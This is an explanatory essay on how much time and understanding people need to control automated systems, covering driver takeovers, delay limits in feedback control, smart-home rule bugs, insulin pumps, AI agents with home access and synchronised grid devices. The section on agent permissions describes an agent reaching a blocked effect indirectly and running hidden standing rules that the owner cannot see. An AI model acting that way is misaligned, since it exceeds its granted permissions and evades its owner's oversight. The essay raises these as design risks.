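If a system allowed only the average takeover time, many drivers would still be reaching for the controls when it ran out. In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent (Claims Journal, 2017). The researchers advised designing for the full range of times instead of the mean or median.

Zhang and colleagues note that the reported averages also leave out participants who never responded. This matters because crashes depend on the slowest responses, such as that of a driver who has fallen asleep. The researchers say their analysis can't establish how much time would be safe.

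*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles to find out how much time drivers should get between a request to take over and the moment the automation reaches its limit. Researchers often set this time budget at 7 seconds for distracted drivers, but an early experiment found that drivers given 7 seconds had a poor grasp of the situation around them. Recommendations in the studies compared range from 5 to 15 seconds.

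From these recommendations, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, measured to the driver's first input, and an average buffer of 6 seconds after that. The buffer gives drivers time to steady the car and choose a manoeuvre, and allows for error in predicting how long they will take.

In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, drivers given 3 seconds to take over did so after 2.07 seconds on average. Those given 11 seconds took an average of 3.47 seconds, and those given 15 took 3.08. Drivers therefore already had control for most of the additional time. Wu and colleagues recommended the longest time budget they tested.

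More notice does not always help. Liang and colleagues found that results improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, but worsen if it is too long. If a request comes too early, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it. The right amount of notice also depends on the speed and the driver. One study found 7 seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h, while another found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

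For this reason, the review recommends an adaptive time budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will take and then adds a buffer. That requires a reliable prediction. The review identifies 23 factors that affect takeover time, many of them interrelated. It also describes methods of measuring a driver's attention and mental state as less well established than sensors in the steering wheel and pedals.

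Results from simulators may also differ from those on the road. Liang and colleagues cite data on 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers and calculate an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half of Zhang and colleagues' figure. Simulator participants may respond more slowly because they know they can't be hurt. But the road average measures only how soon drivers first acted, so it doesn't show that they understood more.

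### Why a first input is not yet understanding

A driver who grabs the steering wheel has physically taken over, but may not yet know why she had to. Researchers differ on which moment to measure. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, count the first manual input to the wheel or pedals. Liang and colleagues count the first conscious input, and exclude actions such as pressing a button or putting both hands back on the wheel. They cite research in which the time drivers took to become physically ready hardly changed between scenarios, perhaps because getting ready is closer to a reflex.

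Experimenters can't observe a conscious decision directly, so they use thresholds. They commonly count the driver as having taken over when the wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10%. This excludes accidental touches, but a startled driver can easily exceed both thresholds without having looked at the road.

Drivers who take over quickly have not necessarily understood the situation, and the evidence suggests that faster takeovers are less safe. A review by Sekadakis and Yannis linked shorter takeover times with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes, according to a summary by NRSO, a road-safety research site at the National Technical University of Athens. Zhang and colleagues also mention experiments in which drivers under time pressure responded quickly but dangerously.

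These findings show that a short takeover time is weak evidence of effective control. They do not show that responding quickly causes crashes, because emergencies produce both fast responses and crashes, and would even if every driver understood the situation perfectly.

Drivers take longer to return their full attention to the road than to put their hands back on the wheel. In road experiments in which a hidden human drove a car that appeared to drive itself, participants could take at least 15 seconds to go back to watching the road as much as they do in ordinary driving, though their hands could have been on the wheel for most of that time.

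A phone alert with a "cancel" button measures the same sort of first input. The manager might tap the button within three seconds of looking at the screen, and the log would record a prompt human response. But if she had not yet spoken to the caretaker, she would not know whether she had prevented a needless shutoff of the clinic's water or let a burst pipe run.

### When an error grows faster than a person can correct it

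In the cases so far, a person has had to act only once, such as by cancelling a command or pressing a brake. Other machines need continual correction to stay stable. A drone, for example, would tip over if its motors stopped adjusting. Without correction, a small error in such a machine grows faster as it gets larger. Control theory shows that there is a limit to how late the corrections can be.

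Let *y* be the error and *p* the rate at which it grows. Left alone, it follows

d*y*/d*t* = *p* *y*

and doubles every ln 2 / *p* seconds. The simplest correction pushes back in proportion to the error. If it arrives after a delay *τ*, and *k* is its strength, the equation becomes

d*y*/d*t* = *p* *y*(*t*) − *k* *y*(*t* − *τ*)

Without a delay, any *k* greater than *p* will bring the error back to zero. With a delay, the correction responds to an error that has since changed. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, prove that no choice of *k* works once the delay reaches 1/*p*. Stabilising the system in this way therefore requires

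*pτ* < 1

An error that doubles every 0.2 seconds has a growth rate of ln 2 / 0.2, or about 3.5 per second, so the response delay must be shorter than about 0.29 seconds. A computer beside the motor can easily respond in that time. By the time a person responded 2.7 seconds later, the error would have doubled more than 13 times and be about 12,000 times its original size.

Kunisch and Rodrigues show that the longest tolerable delay shrinks as the correction gets stronger. It approaches 1/*p* only when *k* is barely greater than *p*. If *k* is twice *p*, the limit falls to about 0.6/*p*, or 0.17 seconds in this example. A strong correction that arrives late continues after the error has gone and creates a new error in the opposite direction.

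Balancing a stick on one hand demonstrates this limit. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) uses a typical human delay of 0.3 seconds, most of it spent processing what the eyes see. A short stick is harder to balance than a long one because it falls faster. In *To react or not to react?* (2014), a study of people balancing a virtual stick, the tilt grows exponentially during the delay. The delay does little harm if it is short compared with the stick's own motion, but if it is long, the person loses control of the stick.

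Leong and Doyle calculate a minimum for how much any controller amplifies errors in what it sees, at the frequency where it performs worst. If the person watches the upper part of the stick, the minimum is e^(*pτ*). This is about 2.6 for a light stick 1.5 metres long and about 3.8 for a stick half that length, which helps explain why a short stick wobbles so much.

With the shorter stick, *pτ* is about 1.3, yet people can balance sticks like that. The limit of 1 applies to the simple equation above and to corrections that depend only on the size of the error. A falling stick follows a more complicated equation, and a person can also respond to how fast it is tipping. A controller can go further by predicting where the system will be when the correction takes effect, as Kunisch and Rodrigues do to overcome the delay in their own problem. But a prediction works only for changes that the model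 includes, so it would be of little use against an unexpected gust of wind.

Engineers normally want a much wider margin than stability alone requires. In his lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) requires *pτ* to be less than 0.33. For the error that doubles every 0.2 seconds, this shortens the permitted delay from 0.29 to about 0.1 seconds. By the same standard, a controller with a delay of 0.02 seconds could balance a rod as short as 4 centimetres, whereas a person with a delay of 0.3 seconds would need one at least about 9 metres long. People can balance far shorter rods, but with so little margin that they soon drop them.

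A person who is late to close a leak valve can still prevent most of the flood. A burst pipe releasing 20 litres a minute keeps releasing water at about that rate, so taking twice as long to close the valve lets out twice as much. A person can't react in time to save a drone that tips over in half a second, so live control has to mean something other than correcting its balance, such as choosing where it flies.

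### Minimum human times in safety rules

Several industries have long barred designers from simply assuming that somebody will step in. Engineers in chemical plants and refineries use the process safety time, which is the time between a failure and the dangerous event it would cause if nothing stopped it. The operator's response and the delays of the sensors and valves must together fit within that time. If they do not, the plant needs an automatic safeguard.

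Two alarm management standards, ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart IEC 62682, treat an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response from an operator. A message that needs no response is only information, however loud it is. The clinic's "valve closed" alert comes too late for the manager to prevent the closure, but it can serve as an alarm for the loss of water if the manager knows how to respond and still has time.

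The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 gives time criteria for deciding when a nuclear plant's design may rely on an operator's action. Some safety analyses follow a 30-minute rule, under which the plant must remain safe for the first half hour of an accident without operator action. Operators may act sooner, but the design cannot rely on their doing so. This gives them time to work out what has gone wrong before the plant's safety depends on them.

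The half-hour figure for nuclear operators is several hundred times the average takeover time in a car. Part of the difference arises because diagnosing a reactor fault is harder than braking for an obstacle. The rest arises because researchers measure how long drivers typically take, while nuclear regulators want a time by which operators will almost certainly have acted.

Road regulators can't give drivers half an hour to respond. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which are level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. When such a system approaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre to stop. These demands are a normal part of using the system, because it may not be able to handle bad weather, road works or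 tunnels.

The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. Since an amendment in 2022 they may operate at up to 130 km/h, but only if they can change lanes during the minimum risk manoeuvre. At 60 km/h a car travels about 45 metres in the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. At 130 km/h it travels nearly 100 metres in that time, and more than 300 metres in Liang and colleagues' average buffer of 8.65 seconds. Higher speeds therefore require sensors with a longer range. Zhang and colleagues suggest that engineers work on this instead of trying to shorten the driver's response by fractions of a second with new kinds of warning.

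Few household devices come with a comparable calculation. A manufacturer could state how long an owner has to cancel an automatic valve closure and what the valve will do if she does not respond. Unless she knows how long she has, the owner has little way of knowing whether she could use the app's cancel button in time.

### Vigilance and the moments automation leaves to people

All these times assume that a person is ready to respond, but automation that works well gives people little reason to stay ready. Psychologists have long known that people who watch for rare signals tend to miss more of them the longer they watch, even when they try hard. This loss of vigilance would affect a guard at a bank of screens as much as a driver.

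Soares and colleagues note that drivers' awareness of their surroundings tends to decline even at levels 1 and 2, where they remain responsible for watching the road. With less to do, they get bored or tired and have more opportunity to do something else. Fatigue can come from long periods of passive watching as well as from hard mental work, according to Liang and colleagues. According to *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement* (2025), preliminary crash data suggest that drivers using level 2 systems may disengage from driving more often, though people who choose to use these systems may differ from those who do not.

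At level 3 of driving automation, the driver must be available to take back control safely but isn't expected to keep her eyes on the road, which Soares and colleagues call a paradox. At level 2, the rules require her constant attention, but she has little to do. The two levels can involve very similar technology and differ mainly in who is responsible for watching the road.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the rare and confusing failures that are hardest to handle. The operator also gets less practice at the ordinary work, so she loses some of the skill needed to handle a failure. She may not have a clear picture of what the system was doing just before it failed, because she was not doing the work herself.

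Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants, but her argument fits the measurements from driving. People respond more slowly the first time than the second, and more slowly when their hands are busy or after their eyes have been closed. Reliable automation makes all three situations more likely. But people also have to intervene less often, so automation can be safer overall even if each intervention goes worse. Her argument is therefore a weak case against automation in general, though a much stronger one against designs that rely on someone to intervene after months with nothing to do.

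A person can fail to notice a problem even when watching for it is their job, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed in March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself at night when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that she had been looking at her phone instead of the road. It also criticised Uber for failing to guard against this inattention, which is a foreseeable result of asking someone to supervise a car that usually needs no help. The car was nominally under live human control, since the operator had the controls and the authority to brake, but that control failed at the first step, noticing the danger.

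The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's level 2 system, hit stopped emergency vehicles. It found that Autopilot had typically given up control only just before the impact. A driver who waited for that moment would have had too little time to look up, understand the situation and steer.

These drivers could, however, have seen the hazard before the handover. At level 2 they had to watch the road themselves, so their time to intervene began when the stopped vehicle came into view. An attentive driver might have had several seconds, while one who relied on the car to signal trouble had almost none.

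## Decisions made in advance: rules, controllers and AI agents

When the clinic's valve closes seven seconds after the sensor gets wet, it carries out a decision that somebody may have made months earlier. Suppose the building manager set the rule "if wet, close" in March, when the ground floor was empty, and the clinic moved in that June. The rule would then apply to the clinic's water without anyone having changed it.

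Deciding in advance gives the manager more time than live control does, so she can take a week over the rule. But she has to decide about a leak that hasn't happened yet, using only conditions that the device can detect. If she leaves more of the decision to the device, she has less to foresee but also knows less about what it will do.

| What the person sets | What she leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
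| A condition and an action | When the condition will occur | "If wet, close the valve" |
| A target and some limits | The size and timing of each action | "Keep my glucose near 110" |
| A goal and some permissions | Which actions to take | "Prevent water damage" |

### Events, states and a valve that closes at six o'clock

Even a short rule can be ambiguous about time. It may refer to an event, which happens at a moment, such as the sensor changing from dry to wet, or to a state, which lasts for a while, such as the sensor being wet or the clinic being closed. Huang and Cakmak, in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, argue that earlier proposals for more complex rules neglected this distinction. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023), a study of how people interpret triggers, reports that Huang and Cakmak also observed that users often confuse the two.

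Suppose the manager decides that staff can deal with leaks until the clinic closes at 6 p.m., and that the valve should close automatically only after that. She writes "if the leak sensor is wet and the clinic is closed, close the valve". Some software would check this rule only when the sensor turns wet, treating the wetness as an event. Other software would treat both conditions as states and close the valve as soon as both were true.

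| What happens | Wetness as an event | Wetness as a state |
|---|---|---|
| A pipe bursts at 5.55 p.m. | Valve stays open all night | Valve closes at 6 p.m. |
| A cleaner spills water at 5.50 p.m. and the sensor is still damp at 6 p.m. | Valve stays open | Valve closes at 6 p.m. |

Each version gets one of the two cases wrong. In the event version, the sensor gets wet while the clinic is open, so the rule does nothing, and no new event triggers it at six o'clock. At 20 litres a minute, a burst pipe that nobody noticed before leaving would release 15,700 litres by seven the next morning. In the state version, the valve closes ten minutes after a harmless spill. If the valve needs a manual reset, the clinic opens the next day without water.

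The event version of the manager's rule lacks a trigger for when the clinic closes. *Automatic Trigger Generation for Rule-based Smart Homes* (Nandi and Ernst, 2016) describes a tool meant to prevent such omissions by analysing a rule's actions to work out which triggers it needs. Nandi and Ernst tested the tool on 96 rules that users had written for openHAB, an open-source home automation platform. Adding the missing trigger to the manager's rule would catch the burst pipe, but it would also close the valve because of the damp floor.

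Other timing errors stop a rule from ever running. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) describes one in Home Assistant, the open-source software that switched the light in the earlier timing tests. To make a rule apply overnight, users combined the conditions "after sunset" and "before sunrise". Home Assistant treats "after sunset" as the period from sunset to midnight, and "before sunrise" as midnight to sunrise. No moment falls in both periods, so the rule never runs. If the manager made this mistake in a rule for closing the valve at night, she might not find out until the first night-time leak.

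Most rules avoid this ambiguity because they have no second condition. *Language and Temporal Aspects* cites an analysis of 1,590 smart-home programs in which 77.9% needed only one trigger and one action, while 16.9% needed several triggers. But people often add a second condition to make a rule safer, as the manager did, so ambiguity may be more common in the rules they have thought about most. *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2025) reports that non-programmers still often mix up events with other kinds of trigger.

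### Predicting what a rule will do

Advance control depends on whether the person who approves a rule knows roughly what it will do. Will Brackenbury and colleagues tested this in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019). They set out the different ways rules can express time, then identified ten classes of bug. Some concern control flow, meaning the order in which rules run and whether they repeat. Others concern timing, as in the manager's rule, or users' mistaken expectations, such as assuming that a valve that closes when the floor gets wet will reopen when it dries.

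The researchers recruited 153 people online and assigned each to one way of expressing time. Participants then had to predict how a series of ready-made rules would behave. Half of the rules contained a bug from one of the ten classes. For most classes, participants found it harder to predict a rule's behaviour correctly when the bug was present.

These participants had not written the rules and did not have to live with them. An owner knows her building better, which should help her. But the researchers had asked the participants to concentrate on one rule at a time, and an owner whose rules seem to work has little reason to reread them.

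Software can check rules for known bugs, but it can't always determine whether the owner would mind them. A separate survey of 447 people examined several techniques that such tools use. Participants had to write policies (statements of what should or shouldn't happen), spot undesirable patterns in rules and correct errors. The share who wrote an appropriate policy ranged from zero in some scenarios to more than 90% in others. Participants did not necessarily object to the patterns that the tools flagged. For example, a rule that closes the valve because the floor is damp is a bug for the clinic, but the owner of a warehouse full of paper might want it.

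Stating the desired result can be easier than writing the rule. With a system called AutoTap, users specify a property that should always hold, such as "the valve is never closed while the clinic is open", and the software generates or repairs rules to satisfy it. Novices made significantly fewer mistakes this way than when they wrote the rules themselves. However, users still have to think of each property. If a manager forgot about the clinic, the rules could satisfy every property the manager specified and still close the valve while the clinic was open.

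### Rules that meet in the same room

Rules that each work as intended can still be unsafe in combination. Ding and Hu (2018), in *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control*, looked for such combinations among 185 official apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform. For instance, one app turns on a heater at a set time, and another opens the windows when the room gets too warm. Together they could open the windows of an empty house, although neither app refers to the other.

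Their system, IoTMon, analysed each app's code to find its triggers and actions. It then used the app's description to identify what the app measured or changed in the physical world. This gave seven physical channels: temperature, humidity, light, location, motion, smoke and leakage. IoTMon also covered four channels within the platform, such as the time and the state of a lock. It linked two apps whenever one app's action affected a channel that the other app used as its trigger:

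trigger 1 → action 1 → shared channel → trigger 2 → action 2

The researchers could analyse 135 of the apps this way. The other 50 were mostly device drivers or services with no physical effect, or requested access to so many functions that the results would have been unreliable. The 135 apps could form 162 different chains.

To find the dangerous chains, Ding and Hu assumed that anything a single official app does is normal, and scored each chain by how far it differed from that. IoTMon flagged 48 chains as risky, and the researchers confirmed 37 of them by hand. In one of the ten highest-scoring chains, a water sensor detects a leak and turns on a lamp, a light sensor detects the lamp, and a second app responds by operating a switch, which might control a heater.

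These chains are possible, but nobody observed them in real homes. A chain forms only if someone installs both apps and puts the devices close enough together. Most of the false alarms came from apps that operate a "switch" without any description of what it controls. A person reading the rules couldn't tell whether the switch runs a lamp or a heater either.

Marghalani and colleagues addressed this problem in 2026 by giving their software a map of the devices, their surroundings and their effects on one another. They tested it on a simulated building with 70 apartments and 203 rules, which they took from public collections and adapted. Of those rules, 88 conflicted with at least one other:

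- 38 involved contradictory commands to the same device;
- 31 worked through the surroundings, as with a heater that warms a room until a motorised window opens, which cools the room and restarts the heater;
- 19 worked through wiring or the position of devices, as with a night-time energy-saving rule that turns off the smart plug powering a security camera.

A language model given only the text of the rules found 42 of the 88 conflicting rules. With the map, it found 70 but also flagged 20 harmless rules. It was much better at finding direct contradictions than conflicts that arise through the devices' surroundings, of which it found only about half. Giving it a few worked examples improved the overall results considerably. The proportion of conflicting rules can't be used to estimate how common the problem is in real homes, because the researchers assembled the building themselves. But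 the comparison does support Ding and Hu's point that the rules alone don't contain enough information. Someone also has to keep the map up to date, and a resident who moves the camera to a different socket is unlikely to think of updating it.

The order in which rules run matters too. In an example from *TAPFixer*, a fan ventilates a home when carbon dioxide builds up. If the level passes 1,000 parts per million within five minutes of the resident's return, another rule finishes first and interrupts the fan, so the air stays bad. If the level rose more slowly, the same rules would work, so a resident who tested them then could wrongly conclude that they were safe.

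### A controller that doses every five minutes

A controller with a target sets the size and timing of each action, so its owner doesn't have to foresee each situation. Automated insulin delivery shows how much a person can hand over to such a controller. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little insulin can make them dangerously ill over hours or days, and too much can make them lose consciousness.

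An automated system consists of a sensor under the skin, an insulin pump and a control program. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, where the level lags behind that in the blood by several minutes. It sends a reading every one to five minutes, depending on the model, and the program uses these readings to adjust the pump. In Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, for example, the program can change the dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A person could not approve every change, especially since some happen during sleep.

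The patient chooses the target, which on the 780G can be 100, 110 or 120 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), with a higher temporary target for exercise. She also enters the carbohydrates in her meals, because injected insulin takes effect too slowly to catch up with the rise in glucose after eating. She can pause the pump or switch to manual mode. She can't take back insulin that the pump has already delivered, but she can eat sugar to counteract it.

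This loop is much slower than the leak valve. Glucose usually takes tens of minutes or longer to move from a safe level to a dangerous one, so a patient who knew the pump was giving the wrong dose would often have time to correct it. However, she relies largely on the sensor to know that the dose is wrong.

Suppose the sensor always reads too low by an amount *b*. If her true glucose is *G*, the controller receives the reading

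*r* = *G* − *b*

and adjusts the insulin until the reading matches the target, *G*\*. Her true glucose then settles at

*G* = *G*\* + *b*

With a target of 110 mg/dL and a sensor that reads 90 too low, her glucose would stay at about 200, above the usual recommended maximum of 180, while her screen showed 110. Real systems are more complicated because they must handle meals and limit how much insulin they give or withhold. But the example shows why good control can hide a bad sensor. The better the controller holds its target, the more normal the screen looks, and no high-glucose alarm would sound.

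In November 2025, Abbott warned customers about a fault of this type in some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then issued an alert that these sensors could give false low readings over an extended period, which might lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or to skip or delay insulin. The problem affected about 3 million sensors in the United States. Abbott had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected with it. None of the deaths were in the United States.

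These figures include people who chose their own doses, so they do not measure the harm from automated delivery. But some automated pumps use the Libre 3 Plus, and a false low reading can cause these pumps to reduce the dose without the patient deciding anything. A pump may withhold insulin through the night while the patient sleeps.

If the sensor's reading doesn't match how they feel, patients can check it by pricking a finger and using a separate blood glucose meter. This takes a minute or two, while high glucose usually takes hours to do serious harm. But a reading of 110 gives a patient no reason to check. If the first sign is that she feels ill, most of those hours may already have passed.

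### Permission for a command, a goal or a standing rule

An insulin controller can change only the dose, while an AI agent with access to a home may be able to choose among dozens of devices. By September 2026 Google had begun to let agents from other companies control devices in Google Home through its Home MCP interface. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems.

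Digital Trends reports that compatible agents include Claude and OpenClaw, and that they can operate cameras and other devices and look through their history. Early access is open to US subscribers to Google's $20-a-month Premium Advanced plan, who must also create a project in Google's cloud service. Google blocks agents from unlocking doors and warns that connecting an agent can lead to "unexpected or even undesired behavior".

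An owner can give a connected agent quite different kinds of permission. When she gives a command, such as "close the valve", she chooses the action and the agent only carries it out. She can check the result straight away.

When an owner gives an agent a goal, such as "prevent water damage while I'm away", the agent has to choose the action. It might close the valve, turn up the heating to keep the pipes from freezing, or do both. Amazon's Alexa+ assistant accepts simple goals like this. Shivam's *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world* describes how a user can complain that a room is too hot, and the assistant turns on the air conditioner. The owner may agree with the goal but dislike the method, for instance if the agent shuts off the clinic's water to protect the basement.

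If the agent has permission to create standing rules, it can set up automations that keep running long after the conversation ends. A new rule can contain any of the timing errors described above and can interact with every rule already in the building. The owner may never read the rule, because she asked only for a result, and it may keep running after she disconnects the agent.

Some research systems let people decide whether to accept the rules that software proposes. Trace2TAP, which generates rules from records of what people do with their devices, ranked its suggestions and let people choose. In a field study in seven offices, participants often picked highly ranked rules, but their priorities differed, and they sometimes preferred rules that scored worse on standard measures of accuracy. An agent that installed the most accurate rule automatically would have overridden those preferences.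 In Marghalani and colleagues' system, the language model can propose a change to a rule but can't apply it until the user approves. This protects users only if they can tell what the changed rule will do, and participants in Brackenbury and colleagues' study often could not tell what a rule would do when it contained a bug.

Home Assistant, which has its own MCP interface, lets users choose the individual devices that an agent can access. Shivam writes that Google's platform sets the restrictions itself, such as the block on unlocking doors. Google's approach protects people who never look at their settings, but Home Assistant's lets the building manager give an agent access to the lights and block its access to the clinic's valve.

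Blocking a command does not necessarily prevent its effect. In the robot vacuum scenario from the first section, an agent with permission to start the vacuum could cause the front door to unlock without sending an unlock command, because the vacuum could set off the hallway's motion sensor and trigger the rule that unlocks the door. To prevent this, the platform would also have to restrict that rule or stop the agent from operating anything that could trigger it.

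The boundary between commands and standing rules can blur in a similar way. Shivam lists device discovery, monitoring, analysis of past events and device control among the functions of Google's interface, but not creating automations. An agent that runs continuously could still keep a rule in its own memory, watch the sensors through the interface and send an ordinary command whenever the rule applied. The home platform would receive only a series of permitted commands, and the owner would not find the rule in her list of automations.

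### How reliably agents schedule future actions

Agents make more mistakes when they schedule actions for later than when they act immediately. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 agents in a simulated home whose temperature, humidity, light and air quality changed as devices ran. The simulated devices followed the Matter standard.

The test consisted of 600 tasks. Half were possible, and half were impossible, for example because the device did not exist or the requested times contradicted each other. In the impossible tasks, the agent had to recognise and explain the problem. In the possible ones, it had to get the correct result and make the necessary checks, such as finding out which devices were in the room, so that it couldn't succeed by guessing.

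Agents carried out direct commands reliably but had the most trouble with scheduling. Some scheduling tasks gave a time ("in ten minutes"), while others depended on another device or required two machines to finish together. Neither different agent software nor additional training on successful examples solved the problem. An agent using GPT-5.1, a model that reasons at length before answering, did substantially better, but it took three to five times as long.

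Seo and colleagues consider that delay too long for real-time use. The delay matters less for decisions made in advance, such as a rule that will first run tonight. Models have improved since these tests, so the results are a poor guide to how often the newest agents fail.

Two of the difficulties would remain with a better model. One is that nobody checks a scheduled command until it runs. The simulator confirms that it has registered the schedule, but not that the commands will work, because devices can change in the meantime. Seo and colleagues designed it this way to match real smart-home platforms. If a command later fails, the agent receives no error message. For example, an agent might schedule a command to open the valve at 6.30 a.m. and tell the clinic that the water will come back on then. If the valve accepts only a manual reset, the command will fail, and the staff won't find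 out until they turn on a tap.

The other difficulty is that a schedule can trigger an action at the estimated time of an event instead of when the event happens. For the request "when the dishwasher finishes, turn off the kitchen lights", the agent is supposed to look up the remaining time and schedule the lights to go off when the cycle should end. If someone opens the dishwasher halfway through to add a cup, the cycle may end later, but the lights will still go off at the original time.

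Even an immediate command can arrive too late. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes a run in which the situation changed after the agent committed to an action but before the action took effect, even though the whole process from observation to action took only 0.4 seconds. When a device follows a schedule, the gap between decision and effect can last all night.

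### Coffee machines that switch themselves off

Handing over a decision may also change the people who used to make it. In *On the Side Effects of Automation in IoT*, Casado-Mansilla, Garaizar and colleagues (2019) studied this with shared capsule coffee machines in ten workplaces in Madrid and Bilbao for more than a year. Employees tended to leave the machines on standby, which wasted electricity.

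The researchers assigned each workplace at random to one of three conditions. In three workplaces, the machines switched themselves off when not in use. In another three, employees could follow the machine's energy use on a website. In the remaining four, lights and other visual hints on the machine helped people decide when to switch it off. Participants answered questionnaires about their environmental attitudes before and after.

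The visual hints reduced wasted energy by 44.5%, automation reduced it by 14.2%, and the website made no difference. The hints left the decision to the employees, so in this case people with some help did better than the automatic switch. But each condition had only three or four workplaces, so one office with unusual habits could have changed the result.

Afterwards, the 16 people with automated machines also had less trust that science and technology would solve environmental problems. The evidence for this change is weak, although Casado-Mansilla and colleagues treat it as statistically significant. The *p*-value was 0.0538, just above the conventional limit of 0.05, and it appears to come from a test for change in only one direction. A test for change in either direction would give about 0.11. The confidence interval for the effect size ran from −0.09 to 0.93, which includes zero, or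 no change.

The researchers also divided the workplaces into three groups by their employees' social and economic backgrounds. In one group, the six people with automated machines showed a similar loss of trust. In another, eight people became less active in helping the environment. These results had *p*-values below 0.05, but the researchers compared several attitudes in several small groups, so some differences were more likely to appear by chance. Only 48 of the 81 people who completed the first questionnaires properly also completed the second, and those who stayed may have felt more strongly about the machines than those who dropped out.

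The questionnaire also asked about technology and the environment in general, and a person can lose faith in technological solutions to pollution without losing trust in a particular coffee machine. The interviews addressed control more directly. At the start, many employees said they liked not having to think about the switch. Later, some of the same people were frustrated that they couldn't operate the machine themselves, especially when they thought it was wasting electricity.

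## When many devices react at once

A false reading from one basement sensor cuts off the water to one clinic. If the sensor's maker sent all its customers an update that made the sensors too sensitive to damp, one humid night could close thousands of valves. Each valve would be following a rule its owner had accepted, and no single building would be worse off than after an ordinary false alarm. But a building manager who looks after fifty of those valves would have fifty closures to deal with in the morning, when every plumber in town would be busy.

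It's easy to calculate how much a simultaneous reaction changes. Take 100,000 water heaters that draw 2 kilowatts (kW) each. If they all disconnect at the same threshold, they remove

100,000 × 2 kW = 200,000 kW = 200 megawatts (MW)

of demand at once. If the disconnections are spread evenly over ten minutes, the same 200 MW goes at 20 MW a minute, and power stations can reduce their output to match. A sudden drop gives them no time to do that. A grid stores very little energy, so supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and an unexpected surplus speeds up the generators.

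### How separate devices come to act together

Large numbers usually make a system steadier. Suppose each of the 100,000 heaters has a 1% chance of being off at any given moment for reasons of its own, such as a full tank of hot water. On average 1,000 will be off. If the heaters switch independently, the number has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of

√(*np*(1 − *p*)) = √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 31

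so it nearly always stays between about 900 and 1,100. If the heaters have some tendency to switch off together, with a correlation *ρ* between any two of them, the standard deviation becomes

√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

A correlation of 0.01 between heaters is too weak to notice by watching two of them, but it raises the standard deviation from 31 to about 1,000. A manufacturer who tests a heater in twenty homes will therefore learn little about how 100,000 of them behave together.

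Devices can become correlated without exchanging messages. If they all disconnect at the same voltage or frequency, the grid synchronises them because they all measure the same thing. Shared software has a similar effect when it gives many devices the same default setting or bug. Devices can also react together to a shared signal, such as a price that falls at midnight, a command from the manufacturer's server or a power cut that turns off every traffic light in a district.

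Feedback can then make the reaction larger. When some devices disconnect, they change the voltage or frequency that the remaining devices measure. Suppose each megawatt that disconnects changes the grid enough to make another *g* megawatts disconnect. An initial loss *D* then grows to

*D* + *gD* + *g*²*D* + … = *D* / (1 − *g*)

as long as *g* is less than 1. With *g* at 0.5 the loss doubles and then stops. If *g* is 1 or more, each wave is at least as large as the one before, and the process continues until something else interrupts it or there is nothing left to disconnect. No test of a single device can reveal *g*, which depends on how many other devices there are and how close they already are to their thresholds.

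### Germany's 50.2 hertz rule

European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. The frequency rises when power stations produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less. In the 2000s, German technical rules required small solar installations to disconnect immediately if the frequency went above 50.2 Hz. This made sense when only a few rooftops had panels, because a high frequency could mean that the local network had become separated from the main grid, and panels that kept feeding it could endanger repair crews.

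The threshold stayed the same while Germany's solar capacity grew to many gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW). Grid operators across continental Europe together kept about 3 GW of fast reserve for the sudden loss of large power stations. By around 2011, the solar installations set to disconnect at 50.2 Hz could have taken much more than that off the grid on a sunny day. A modest surplus of power would have pushed the frequency over the threshold, and the panels would have disconnected all at once, turning the surplus into a severe shortage.

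Engineers recognised the danger before it caused a blackout. A federal ordinance of 2012 required changes to more than 300,000 existing installations, mainly so that they would no longer all respond at the same frequency. Advance estimates put the cost at between tens of millions of euros and well over a hundred million. The inverters, which convert a panel's output for use on the grid, measured the frequency locally. Grid companies could change the setting remotely on only a few, so electricians generally had to visit them.

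Neither the householder nor the installer could have found this problem by examining the installation, because it worked as the rules required. The danger became apparent only when someone added up the capacity of all the installations in the country that shared the same setting. Controlling a large group of devices in advance therefore requires someone to count them, and to recount them as the group grows.

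### Data centres that left the grid together

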